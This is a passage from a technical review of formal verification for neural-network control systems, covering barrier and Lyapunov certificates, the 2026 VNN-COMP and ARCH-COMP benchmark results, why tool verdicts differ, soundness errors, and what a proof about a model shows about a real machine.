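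For the original controller, they compared the method with 10,000 random simulations from each grid point. The simulations missed many unsafe states that the analysis identified, since random errors rarely all point in the most harmful direction. In a separate test with a small ReLU controller and one obstacle, NNV's set of potentially unsafe states was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as theirs. Part of this advantage may come from the grid, because a grid solution has numerical error that it doesn't account for, whereas tools like NNV make their sets large enough to include such error. The grid also limits the method to systems with few state variables. With 100 points per variable, a system with three variables needs a million points, and the twelve-variable quadrotor would need 10²⁴.

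### How much a proof about generated images is worth

A real photograph may differ from every image the generator can draw, and the proof by Katz and colleagues says nothing about the aircraft's behaviour in that case. They state this limit themselves, as do Cai and colleagues. The other methods avoid generated images, or at least a generative network, but make assumptions of their own:

| Study | What replaces the camera | Numbers per image | What the result rests on |
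|---|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues | X-Plane's rendered images | not needed for the search | the simulator resembles reality, and the sampled runs are typical |
| Katz and colleagues | a generative network | 128 | the generator can draw every relevant image |
| Cai and colleagues | a generative network | 24 times as many for braking as for taxiing | the same, for each unrolled step |
| Păsăreanu and colleagues | measured error frequencies | 216,000 | representative test images and stable conditions |
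| Lin and colleagues | limits on the estimation error | not needed for the proof | no error exceeds the limits |

Katz and colleagues respond to the objection by measuring how well the generator covers the training data. For each training image, they search for the most similar image the generator can produce and calculate the distance between the two, on a scale where changing one pixel from white to black counts as 1. They then compute the share of training images that are within a chosen distance of their closest match, which they call recall. Using recall, they could clearly identify the generator that had learned to leave out the dashes.

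Recall cannot detect gaps in the training images. These came from a 200-metre stretch of one runway, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. A generator could therefore have high recall without producing a runway intersection or an afternoon shadow, two of the things that misled TaxiNet. The images also came from the X-Plane simulator, so even a perfect generator would reproduce simulated images, not real camera images.

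A small distance doesn't guarantee that the proof carries over to a real image either, because tiny changes to an image can alter a network's output considerably. The proof would cover a real image at distance r only if the verifier had also checked every image within r of the generated ones. Katz and colleagues mention adding this kind of pixel noise to their method as future work. Doing so would bring back some of the difficulty that the generator removed, because the noise can change each of the 128 pixels separately.

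Cai and colleagues make a more modest claim for the approach, that its analysis goes beyond simulation and testing. It can also uncover weaknesses in the steering or the network unrelated to unusual images.

Lin and colleagues replace the images with an error limit, which engineers can check on a real aircraft by comparing the network's estimates with precise position measurements. They don't have to decide whether a photograph looks like something an image generator could produce. But the limit may not hold in conditions missing from the data they collect. The racing car's lidar model, for example, was accurate except when a beam hit a reflective surface.

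## Properties without a time limit

A reachable set computed for ten seconds covers only those ten seconds. Extending the horizon still leaves later times unchecked, and each additional control step adds over-approximation error. Another kind of proof covers a single control step from every state in a region, instead of following runs through time, and shows that a step from a good state always leads to another good state.

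Let g be the map from one reading of the state to the next, with the controller and the plant both inside it, so that x(k+1) = g(x(k)). Four terms describe what can be proved about g in discrete time:

- An invariant set S is a set that no run leaves: if x is in S, so is g(x). If S contains the initial set and no unsafe state, every run is safe forever.
- A barrier function h describes such a set by a formula. It needs h(x) ≥ 0 for every initial state, h(x) < 0 for every unsafe state, and h(g(x)) ≥ 0 whenever h(x) ≥ 0. A common stronger version of the last condition is h(g(x)) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x), with γ between 0 and 1, so h can lose only a fixed share of its value per step.
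- A Lyapunov function V shows that runs settle at a resting point x*. It needs V(x*) = 0, V(x) > 0 everywhere else in the region, and V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x other than x*.
- The region of attraction of x* contains all states from which runs converge to x*. If V decreases throughout a bounded set of the form V(x) ≤ c, no run leaves that set, and (for continuous g and V) the whole set belongs to the region of attraction.

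Barrier and Lyapunov functions are both certificates, meaning anyone can check them without knowing how they were found. In continuous time, the conditions are similar but use the rate of change of h or V instead of the difference between two values.

### A certificate for the one-neuron controller

The one-neuron controller from the section on reachability has the map

g(x) = x − 0.5·ReLU(x).

One candidate Lyapunov function for the resting point 0 is V(x) = x². If x is positive, the state halves and V falls from x² to 0.25x². If x is negative, the state doesn't move, so V stays the same and the decrease condition fails. No other function of the state would work either, because a run that starts at −1 stays at −1, so the function's value can't decrease along it. The region of attraction of 0 consists of 0 and the positive numbers.

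The set [0, 2] is still invariant, because g maps it into [0, 1]. The set [−1, 2] is also invariant, although runs from its negative part never make progress towards the goal. Invariance guarantees only that a run stays in the set, and showing progress towards a goal requires a Lyapunov function or something like it. The set [1, 2] isn't invariant, since a run from 1 goes to 0.5.

For the property x ≥ 0, the barrier function can be h(x) = x. Whenever x ≥ 0, h(g(x)) = 0.5x, which is also at least 0. This proves the property for unlimited time, whereas interval arithmetic needed 29,524 pieces to prove it for ten steps. The proof covers only the moments when the controller reads the state. Here x also stays at least 0 between readings because it moves in a straight line from one to the next, but a plant with more complicated motion needs a separate argument for the time between readings.

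### One query for the whole loop

Certificates matter for benchmarks because tools made for isolated networks can check them. Suppose V(x) = |x| instead of x². Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the change in V over one step is itself a small ReLU network:

D(x) = V(g(x)) − V(x) = −0.5·ReLU(x).

"Is D(x) negative for every x from 0.1 to 2?" is an ordinary open-loop question. The answer is yes, because D is never above −0.05 on that interval. The answer is no for x from −1 to 2, because x = −0.5 is a counterexample.

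Li and colleagues describe the general construction for α,β-CROWN. The controller computes a command from the state x, and the plant's equations compute the next state from x and that command. Two copies of the certificate evaluate the old and the new state, and a final layer subtracts one value from the other. The verifier treats the whole computation as one function F and tries to prove F(x) > 0 on a box of states. CROWN's lower bound on F is linear, so it is smallest at a corner of the box. The signs of its coefficients determine which corner, so checking the box takes a single evaluation of the bound. If the result isn't positive, the verifier splits the box. Switching from a Lyapunov function to another kind of certificate usually requires changing only a few lines of code.

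The number of pieces depends on how close the check comes to the resting point. With V(x) = x² and plain interval arithmetic, the next state from a piece [a, b] is at most b − 0.5a, so the computed change in V is at most (b − 0.5a)² − a². This is negative if b is less than 1.5a, so eight pieces cover the range from 0.1 to 2, and 19 cover the range from 0.001 to 2. No finite number of pieces reaches 0, where V is already zero and can't decrease.

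Tools get around this with a small tolerance. In an example by Li and colleagues, the condition is

V(g(x)) − V(x) + 0.1·V(x) < 10⁻⁶

for all states in a square from −2 to 2. Apart from the tolerance, V has to lose at least a tenth of its value per step. Once V has fallen to about 10⁻⁵, though, a tenth of it is no more than the tolerance, and the condition no longer forces a decrease. So the proof shows that runs end up close to the resting point, without showing that they converge to it. If V is the squared distance, "close" means within about 0.003. That would be too coarse for CartPole, which allows deviations of only 0.001, but users can choose a smaller tolerance.

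A decrease throughout a box also doesn't mean that runs stay in the box. In an invented system with two state variables and the map (x, y) → (2y, x/8), the function V = x² + 16y² loses three quarters of its value at every step, from any starting point. Yet a run from (0, 2) goes to (4, 0), outside the square where both variables lie between −2 and 2. If a tool has checked V only inside the square, the proof covers only the largest set V ≤ c that fits into it. Here that set is the ellipse x² + 16y² ≤ 4, which fills about 20% of the square, while the true region of attraction is the whole plane. Li and colleagues call the condition in their example simplified, partly for this reason, and treat the region of attraction separately.

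### LSNC-ReLU and cersyve

VNN-COMP includes two benchmarks of this kind. The α,β-CROWN team proposed LSNC-ReLU, which concerns the Lyapunov function of a neural controller for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The six inputs are the quadrotor's state variables, and the network has only 275 parameters. Ladner and colleagues explain that a small ReLU network, trained to approximate the quadrotor's motion, replaces the physical equations. The benchmark therefore needs no sines or cosines, and more tools can read it. However, a proof applies only to the approximation, and extending it to the physical equations would require a bound on the difference between the two.

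Each of the 80 instances covers a ring c₁ < V(x) < c₂ with randomly chosen limits. The rings exclude the equilibrium, which avoids the problem that the decrease in V vanishes there. But random rings may not together cover a complete region, so solving the benchmark doesn't prove that the controller is stable. The property is false in twelve of the instances.

The other benchmark, cersyve, covers safety in common control tasks with two to six state variables. Each network (1,000 to 4,000 parameters) contains the plant, the controller, the safety constraint and a learned certificate. A tool has to prove two inequalities for every state in a bounded state space. One ensures that every state in the certificate's safe set satisfies the constraint, and the other that the set is invariant. Most VNN-COMP benchmarks cover only small regions around sample inputs, or part of the input space.

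According to its description, cersyve has nine tasks with two networks each, one with a pre-trained certificate and one with a fine-tuned one. The competition's statistics list only 12 networks with one instance each, six true and six false. This would fit six tasks in which fine-tuning repaired a faulty certificate, but the published results don't identify the networks.

The next table gives the 2026 results for both, and for LinearizeNN, a related benchmark discussed below. Each entry shows how many true properties a tool proved and how many false ones it refuted. A dash means no result.

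| Tool | LSNC-ReLU (68 true, 12 false) | cersyve (6 true, 6 false) | LinearizeNN (59 true, 1 false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 68 and 12 | 6 and 6 | 59 and 1 |
| Vibecheck | 68 and 12 | 6 and 6 | 59 and 1 |
| NeuralSAT | — | 6 and 6 | 59 and 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 and 8 | 5 and 6 | 59 and 1 |
| CORA | — | 5 and 6 | 59 and 1 |
| NNV | 0 and 9 | 1 and 4 | 59 and 1 |
| ACT | — | 3 and 6 | — |
| nnenum | — | 0 and 3, one wrong | 59 and 1 |
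| n2v | — | 0 and 6 | 53 and 1 |
| SuperSimple | — | 0 and 6 | 14 and 1 |
| SobolBox | — | 0 and 6 | 59 (by sampling) and 1 |
| Bright | — | — | 59 and 1 |

A thirteenth tool, Agate, scored nothing on any of the three because a bug made its counterexamples invalid.

On cersyve, the false instances were easy. α,β-CROWN refuted each in about 0.2 seconds, and even the sampling tool SobolBox found all six counterexamples. The tools differed more on the true instances. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier that computes CROWN bounds without splitting, proved none of the six, so a single round of bounds was evidently not enough. On the hardest true instance, α,β-CROWN took 2.8 seconds, Vibecheck 10.6 and NeuralSAT 87, and no other tool finished.

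Only two tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, proved anything on LSNC-ReLU, and both solved it completely. α,β-CROWN's developers might have an advantage on their own benchmark, but Vibecheck matched their tool's result. Developers at Stony Brook University wrote Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

In 2025, five tools entered cersyve, and only α,β-CROWN and PyRAT entered LSNC-ReLU. CORA entered neither, so its five proofs on cersyve in 2026 are new. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, α,β-CROWN gained a technique in 2025 for discarding parts of a split region that cannot contain a counterexample. Its developers report that this more than halved the time to verify neural Lyapunov functions.

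### A controller benchmark without a closed loop

LinearizeNN looks similar, since its network also comes from a control system. It is the small taxiing network of Katz and colleagues joined to their image generator, with 203,000 parameters and four inputs. Arjomandbigdeli and Bak had replaced this controller with a set of linear functions, one for each region of inputs, plus a margin for the error. Each instance asks whether the margin is wide enough in one region:

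Ax + b + l ≤ N(x) ≤ Ax + b + u,

where l and u are the lower and upper ends of the margin. The competition's file format could not relate a network's output to its input, so they added a connection that copies the input to the output side and a layer that computes the linear function.

The query doesn't include the plant's motion, so a proof shows only that the linear function is a valid substitute for the controller in that region. A reachability tool could then use this simpler function to analyse the closed loop, and any claim about the aircraft would have to come from that analysis. In the one false instance, the margin is too narrow and the linear function isn't a valid substitute.

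Nine tools gave the right answer on all 60 LinearizeNN instances, although its network has more than 700 times as many parameters as the one in LSNC-ReLU. Longer time limits explain part of this, averaging 15 minutes per instance for LinearizeNN and about 27 seconds for LSNC-ReLU. The queries also differ. The region in LSNC-ReLU is a six-dimensional ring, which is awkward for tools that work with boxes, and the benchmark includes the plant and the certificate as well as the controller.

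### What a certificate costs

A certificate check has no time horizon, so over-approximation error can't build up from one control step to the next, as it probably does on CartPole. A Lyapunov function V that falls fast enough could also prove that CartPole meets its deadline. If V were the squared distance from the resting point, the required 100-fold reduction in distance would mean a 10,000-fold reduction in V, or about 2.3% per step over 400 steps. The verifier would check once that V falls at this rate from every state in the region.

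Somebody has to find V first, though, and a failed attempt proves nothing about the system. For the invented map (x, y) → (2y, x/8), the obvious candidate x² + y² rises from 1 to 4 in the step from (0, 1), although every run converges to zero. Weighting y² by 16 gives x² + 16y², which falls at every step from any nonzero point. For a linear map with two variables, a textbook method finds such weights. For a neural controller and a nonlinear plant, researchers usually train a second network as the certificate.

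Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) describe a common way to do this in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*. They start with a controller trained by reinforcement learning or imitation, then train it further together with the certificates. A verifier searches for states that violate the conditions, training continues with those states added, and the loop repeats until the verifier finds none. Because this also changes the controller, the final proof applies to the adjusted controller rather than the original. In benchmarks with a fixed network, such as those in ARCH-COMP, only the certificate may change, which makes a valid one harder to find.

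Size is another obstacle. A single certificate for a group of robots needs the states of all of them as its input. Zhou and colleagues instead give each robot its own function, which may depend on its neighbours. In a simple case with two robots, the conditions could be

V₁' ≤ −2V₁ + V₂ and V₂' ≤ V₁ − 2V₂.

V₁ may rise for a while if V₂ is much larger, but adding the two lines shows that the sum V₁ + V₂ falls at a rate of at least V₁ + V₂, so both robots approach their goals. Barrier functions with similar links between neighbours keep the robots from colliding. Zhou and colleagues also transfer controllers and certificates from small groups to larger ones with the same local structure, and their verification conditions allow for errors in the plant model. They tested the approach on simulated groups of robots and lines of vehicles.

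Reachability analysis can also sometimes prove a property for unlimited time. If the reachable set at one reading lies inside the set at an earlier reading, the tool has already covered every state the system can reach later. Katz and colleagues' analysis of the taxiing aircraft ended this way, when the reachable set stopped changing near the centreline. This method doesn't require guessing a certificate, but it works only if the system's dynamics shrink the set faster than over-approximation widens it.

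### Would a certificate settle the docking benchmark?

Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study that used combined Lyapunov and barrier certificates to verify reinforcement learning controllers for aerospace. Spacecraft docking is a natural application, but a certificate for it would usually prove a different property from the one in the competition's docking benchmark, which requires the spacecraft to obey a speed limit for 40 seconds.

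The obvious candidate for a barrier function is the margin below the limit:

h = 0.2 + 2n · distance − speed.

For h to work as a certificate without a time limit, the network must keep the spacecraft below the speed limit from every permitted state, including states right next to the target. No run in the benchmark reaches those states within 40 seconds, so the network could satisfy the benchmark and still brake too late in the last few metres, which would rule out h.

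A certificate would settle the benchmark only if it applied to the competition's own 512-neuron controller rather than a retrained one. Its safe set would have to contain all the initial states, including those almost at the speed limit. It would also have to show that the system stays safe during the second between two readings.

If the property only has to hold for the 40 seconds, a one-step check could leave out states closer than about 83 units to the target, because a spacecraft that obeys the speed limit can't get any closer in that time. The check would still have to cover every permitted speed at the remaining distances, including speeds exactly at the limit, where the network has no margin.

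## When verdicts can be compared and what they show about a real machine

Two tools that attempt the same benchmark can analyse different systems or different properties, so their verdicts may disagree without either being wrong.

### Different versions of the same benchmark

immrax lets the network respond continuously, while the other three tools of 2026 hold each command until the next reading. The one-neuron controller from the section on reachability shows what this can change. With the hold, the state falls from 2 to 1 in half a second, because the command stays at −2. Without the hold, the command weakens as the state falls, and the state only gets down to 1.21. So "x is at most 1.1 after half a second" is true with the hold and false without it. For "x is at least 0.55", the answers are reversed, since a run from 1 reaches 0.5 with the hold and 0.61 without it.

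On the single pendulum, the three tools that use the hold proved that the angle stays between 0 and 1 from 0.5 seconds on. According to Sasaki and colleagues, immrax's developers simulated a run without the hold from the upper corner of the initial set, and the pendulum missed the 0.5-second deadline. Both verdicts can be right, and the reason may be the same as in the example. A network that pushes less as the pendulum nears its goal would push slightly harder with the hold, because it would act on an older reading. Since the hold lasts only 0.05 seconds, the pendulum probably meets the deadline by a small margin.

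immrax's result for attitude control is harder to interpret, because the 2026 report marks the property as falsified in a table but describes it as verified in the text. The closing discussion then names attitude control as a benchmark on which leaving out the hold can change the outcome. The 2025 report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues contains the same mark and the same description, and its discussion adds that immrax found counterexamples on both benchmarks. For the pendulum, the reports show a violating run. For attitude control, they show only a computed reachable set and the unsafe region.

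A wrong mark in the table seems more likely, since the developers would presumably have plotted a counterexample if they had one. The mistake would also be easy to make, because the benchmark's stated aim is to show that the specification does not hold. Only checking the tool's output would settle this.

A third version of most benchmarks exists for tools that work in discrete time. It uses the forward Euler formula

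x(k+1) = x(k) + f(x(k)) · Δt,

which applies the rates of change at the start of a step to the whole step. Suppose the pendulum starts at an angle of 1.175 with a rate of 0.2, and the network produces a constant acceleration of −2.3. After 0.5 seconds, the true angle is 1.175 + 0.1 − 0.2875 = 0.9875, which meets the deadline. Ten Euler steps of 0.05 seconds give 1.016, which misses it. A verdict from a discrete-time tool such as OVERT therefore can't simply be set beside one from CORA.

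None of the tools checked the VerticalCAS specification as written. It covers every acceleration the pilot may choose, but each run uses only the middle acceleration or only the "worst" one, meaning the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. With an initial climb rate of −22.5, CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the property for the middle acceleration and refuted it for the worst.

The original specification permits runs with the worst choices, so a single violation in such a run refutes it for a climb rate of −22.5, as it does for −25.5 and −28.5. The initial set contains all four climb rates, so the benchmark's specification is false as written. The "verified" result for the middle choice at −22.5 covers only a pilot who always picks the middle.

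For −19.5, the tools verified both rules, but this doesn't prove the full specification. The worst choice is only the worst for the next second, and a milder acceleration now might lead the network to issue a more harmful advisory later. A tool could check every sequence of choices separately, of which there are at most 59,049. CORA took 0.118 seconds for one, so checking them all would take about two hours if the others take no longer.

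Developers can also interpret the plain-text specifications differently. In the VerticalCAS description, τ, the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, falls by one every second, but the printed formula adds one. CORA's plots show τ falling, so its developers evidently followed the description. Sasaki and colleagues suggest a single file that would specify the property, the control period and the connection between network and plant. VNN-COMP's experience supports this idea. Ladner and colleagues explain that the first version of its property format had no well-defined syntax, so tools accepted subtly different variants. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar, and every benchmark in the 2026 main track was available in that version.

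### Custom code, tuning and common hardware

Neither CORA nor JuliaReach supports VerticalCAS's combination of discrete time and several networks, so their developers wrote separate programs for it. The agreement on the VerticalCAS verdicts is mainly evidence about those programs, and it is fairly good evidence because NNV returned the same eight verdicts in 2025.

Developers also tune their tools for each benchmark. JuliaReach's error tolerance, for instance, ranges from 10⁻⁹ for the pendulums to 0.5 for docking, and for the single pendulum its developers split the initial set into twelve boxes of unequal size. Someone with a new system would have to find such settings alone. The published verdicts show what each tool can do when its own developers run it on a familiar problem and have time to experiment.

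All tools in the neural network category ran on the same server, with a 64-core processor and 995 gigabytes of memory. Before the report was written, developers had to submit each tool as a Docker image, which packages the tool with all the software it depends on. This rules out results that appear only on a developer's own computer. The server may still slow some tools down more than others. Its published specification lists no graphics processor, which CROWN-Reach and immrax can both use.

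Rerunning a program from its Docker image reproduces its result, whether or not that result is correct. immrax's attitude control result had the same mark in 2025 and 2026, and repeating the run did not resolve the contradiction. Checking whether a program encodes the right benchmark requires reading its code, which the competition publishes.

Khandait and colleagues report that participants in the falsification category used their own machines and different versions of MATLAB and Simulink. The number of simulations a tool needs doesn't depend on the computer's speed, so it is a better basis for comparing these tools than run time.

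### Checking a reported failure

The Euler calculation for the pendulum produced a violation that does not occur in the true motion. Simulators normally use far more accurate formulas, but small errors remain. JuliaReach and CORA therefore compute a reachable set around a violating run and report a failure only if the whole set breaks the limit at some moment. CROWN-Reach relies on ordinary simulation, but JuliaReach and CORA confirmed its verdict with such sets on the airplane and on the double pendulum with the "more robust" controller.

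In the falsification category, an independent program has checked the results since 2021. Participants submit each run's starting conditions and input signal. The checker tests whether the input stays within the permitted range, whether the run violates the requirement, and whether the reported robustness is consistent with the verdict. Khandait and colleagues stress that they have no indication of cheating and are looking for technical and human errors.

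One such error concerned a requirement on an engine's fuel control, for which the throttle angle must stay below 61.2 degrees. Some of ARIsTEO's inputs had throttle angles just below this limit, but the file format rounded them up to exactly 61.2, so the checker rejected them. Khandait and colleagues conclude that the checker and the participants were both correct.

Other violations disappeared because the tool and the checker interpreted the formula differently. FalCAuN reported violations of CC4, a requirement on the line of five cars, in all ten runs, but the checker did not confirm the result. From every moment in the first 65 seconds, CC4 demands that within 30 seconds the gap between the last two cars begins a five-second stretch of at least 8:

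G[0,65] F[0,30] G[0,5] (gap ≥ 8).

FalCAuN divides time into five-second intervals on this model. Suppose the gap is at least 8 from second 11 to second 17, from 31 to 37, and so on every 20 seconds, and below 8 the rest of the time. CC4 then holds, because a long enough stretch always begins within 30 seconds. But none of the intervals 10–15, 15–20 and so on lies inside a stretch, so FalCAuN can miss every stretch and report a violation. The tool tracks the highest and lowest values within an interval, which prevents the error for simpler formulas but not for nested ones like CC4.

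Some discrepancies remain unexplained. Part-X reported violations of two fuel-control requirements in all ten runs, and the checker confirmed none of them. For the magnet, it confirmed the violations from ForeSee and GLLMPro but not those from ARIsTEO and ATheNA. The organisers plan to look for bugs in the checker and add support for the F-16 and the synthetic models.

VNN-COMP had a more basic problem, because its earlier rules allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. For example, if a network returns its input unchanged and inputs range from 0 to 1, it is true that the output never exceeds 1.00005. But with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, a tool could submit 1.0001 as a counterexample, and the rules would accept it.

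Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on that input in one fixed software environment and check the output. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample counts as proof that other tools' "holds" verdicts are wrong. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample gets its points, but the other tools lose none. In the example, a tool could submit the input 1 and still earn full points for a wrong answer. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because the reference environment also rounds numbers.

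All these checks apply to failures. Anyone can rerun a counterexample, and engineers who have the real machine can try it there too. Rechecking a "verified" verdict means rerunning the whole analysis.

### From "verified" to "the machine is safe"

A proof about a benchmark supports a claim about a physical machine only if five premises are true:

1. The tool is sound, so the property is true of the model.
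2. The network on the machine issues the same commands as the one in the model, at the same times.
3. The equations describe how the machine moves.
4. The machine starts from a state in the initial set.
5. The property captures what people mean by safety.

### Errors in the tools

A program can have bugs even when the method it implements is sound. VNN-COMP provides the best evidence of such bugs because it penalises wrong answers. Apart from Agate, whose counterexamples were invalid, Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT in the 2026 main track, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, ten for ACT, two for SobolBox and one each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. These counts include missing counterexamples, so not all of the incorrect results are false proofs. NeuralSAT also gave 2,637 correct answers, and α,β-CROWN gave 3,164.

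A tool with few incorrect results isn't necessarily sound. SobolBox had only two, although it relies on sampling and is unsound by design. Sampling gives a wrong answer only when a violation exists and the samples miss it, which may be rare in a given set of problems. A false proof can also go undetected in the competition, because it is found only if another tool produces a counterexample.

Two VNN-COMP benchmarks address this problem. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples placed where standard search methods are unlikely to find them. SAT ReLU consists of 100 logic formulas rewritten as networks. Half were generated to have a solution and half to have none, so the right answer to each is known. The twelve closed-loop benchmarks include no such problems.

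Rounding can make a verifier unsound even if its code has no bugs. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the representable numbers just above 16,777,216 are 2 apart, while subtracting first gives 1. Rounding errors inside a network are usually much smaller, but they can still make a computed bound slightly too low or too high. A verifier can prevent this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, as careful interval arithmetic does. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact arithmetic.

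The best evidence for the closed-loop verdicts is agreement between tools. In the 2026 results, at least two of the three tools that use the hold proved each of the 14 true properties, and their verdicts never conflicted. The tools use different set representations and largely separate code, so the same bug is unlikely to affect all of them. But they all start from the same benchmark descriptions, so an error there would affect every tool.

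A tool can also check its own results, as ACT does by comparing its computed bounds with sampled runs of the network, since a single sample outside the bounds reveals a mistake. The same test works for reachable sets, and many of the plots in the ARCH-COMP reports show simulated runs inside the computed set. But the test can't detect that a set is too small in a region no sample reaches. A stronger safeguard would be a written proof that a small, separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a long-term goal for VNN-COMP.

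### The deployed network and the plant

A network can change in several ways when engineers install it on a machine. ARCH-COMP distributes its controllers in up to three file formats, and some need extra arithmetic outside the file. For the large TORA controller, the command is the network's output minus 10, and for the unicycle it is each output minus 20. An engineer who forgets the subtraction installs a different controller. The machine may also use less precise arithmetic than the verifier, to save memory or time.

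Small rounding differences are probably the least serious of these problems. If rounding changed both thrust components on the docking spacecraft by 0.0001, always in the worst direction, the speed would change by less than 0.0005 in 40 seconds, ignoring the network's reaction. The smallest starting margin is much larger, at about 0.007. Engineers who can bound the error can also add it to the command in the model, and the proof then covers every error up to that size.

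Delay is more serious. The models assume that a new command takes effect the moment the sensors are read, but reading sensors and running a network take time. If the one-neuron controller issued each command a full control step late, a run from 1 would go to 1, 0.5, 0 and then −0.25. This violates x ≥ 0, which holds in the model without the delay. A model can include a known delay by storing the last command as an extra state variable, but this makes the system to be analysed larger.

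Relying on the equations is a bigger assumption, because every model leaves something out. CartPole's equations may not describe any possible object. They place the pole's centre of mass 0.41 metres from the pivot. A body of 0.08 kilograms with its centre of mass there has a moment of inertia (its resistance to being turned) of at least 0.08 × 0.41² ≈ 0.0134, but the published value is 0.0105. This may be a misprint or an error in the model. Either way, a proof about these equations is weak evidence that a real pole would stay within 0.001 of its target.

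Other simplifications are harmless, as a short estimate can show. The docking equations are a first-order approximation of orbital motion. The orbital rate implies an orbit with a radius of about 7,200 kilometres, while the two spacecraft are less than 200 metres apart. The orbital terms in the equations change the speed by only about 0.015 metres per second in 40 seconds, and the neglected terms are tens of thousands of times smaller. The model also assumes perfect thrusters, and inaccurate ones would matter far more.

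The usual way to handle an imperfect model is to add a disturbance term, an unknown quantity w within fixed limits that the proof must cover. Even a tiny disturbance can change a verdict. The earlier proof that the one-neuron system keeps x ≥ 0 forever assumes exactly x' = u. With x' = u + w and a constant w of −0.01, each control step turns x into 0.5x − 0.005, and a run starting at 1 becomes negative after seven steps. The weaker property x ≥ −0.1 would still hold for the first ten steps. A property that the model satisfies with some margin is therefore more useful on a real machine than one it only just satisfies.

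The limits on w also have to be realistic. The unicycle benchmark, the only one in the suite with such a term, allows an unknown acceleration of up to 0.0001. If the units are metres and seconds, a slope of only one centimetre per kilometre changes a car's acceleration by that much.

Engineers can derive the limits from measurements, an approach called conformance testing. They record runs of the real machine and enlarge the disturbance in the model until the model can reproduce all of them. A proof for the enlarged model covers the recorded behaviour, including effects missing from the equations. It may not cover conditions absent from the recordings, which could include reflective surfaces like those that misled the F1TENTH car.

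Runtime monitoring is the remaining defence for conditions outside the recordings. A program on the machine compares each measured state with the set the model predicted. If the state lies outside that set, the model is wrong, and the program switches control to a simpler backup, such as an emergency brake. This only helps if the backup has enough time to act. The F1TENTH car travels at up to 2.4 metres per second and must stay 0.3 metres from the walls. At top speed, a car heading straight for a wall from that distance would hit it in 0.125 seconds, little more than one control step.

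### Starting states and the meaning of the property

Most initial sets in the suite are tiny compared with the range of states a machine encounters in use. The unicycle's set spans 0.05 in each position coordinate and 0.01 in heading and speed. Covering a 10-by-10 area, all headings, and speeds from 0 to 2 with sets of this size would take about five billion analyses, or more than a thousand years at JuliaReach's seven seconds each. Many of those analyses would also fail, because the network may not work from every starting state.

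A proof for a small set of initial states can still be useful if the machine switches the network on only when its state lies in that set. A spacecraft could check this before it starts its final approach. But the check depends on measurements, so it must ensure that the state is in the set even when the measurement error is as large as it can be. The unicycle's initial headings span only about 0.57 degrees. If the heading sensor can be wrong by 0.3 degrees in either direction, no reading could confirm that the true heading is in that range. This approach therefore needs initial sets considerably wider than the sensor error, which are harder to verify.

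The last premise is the hardest to test, because no tool can compare a formula with what its author intended. A true property can still miss the danger. The VerticalCAS property, for instance, covers only the period up to 15 seconds before the aircraft lose their horizontal separation. Engineers can reduce this risk by starting from a list of possible accidents and writing at least one property for each.

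They can also test a property on a deliberately bad controller. If it passes, the property doesn't test what it was meant to. For example, a car that never brakes would pass the cruise-control property with its 5-second horizon but fail with a 7-second one. Neither method helps with a hazard missing from the model, such as a pedestrian who steps between the two cars.
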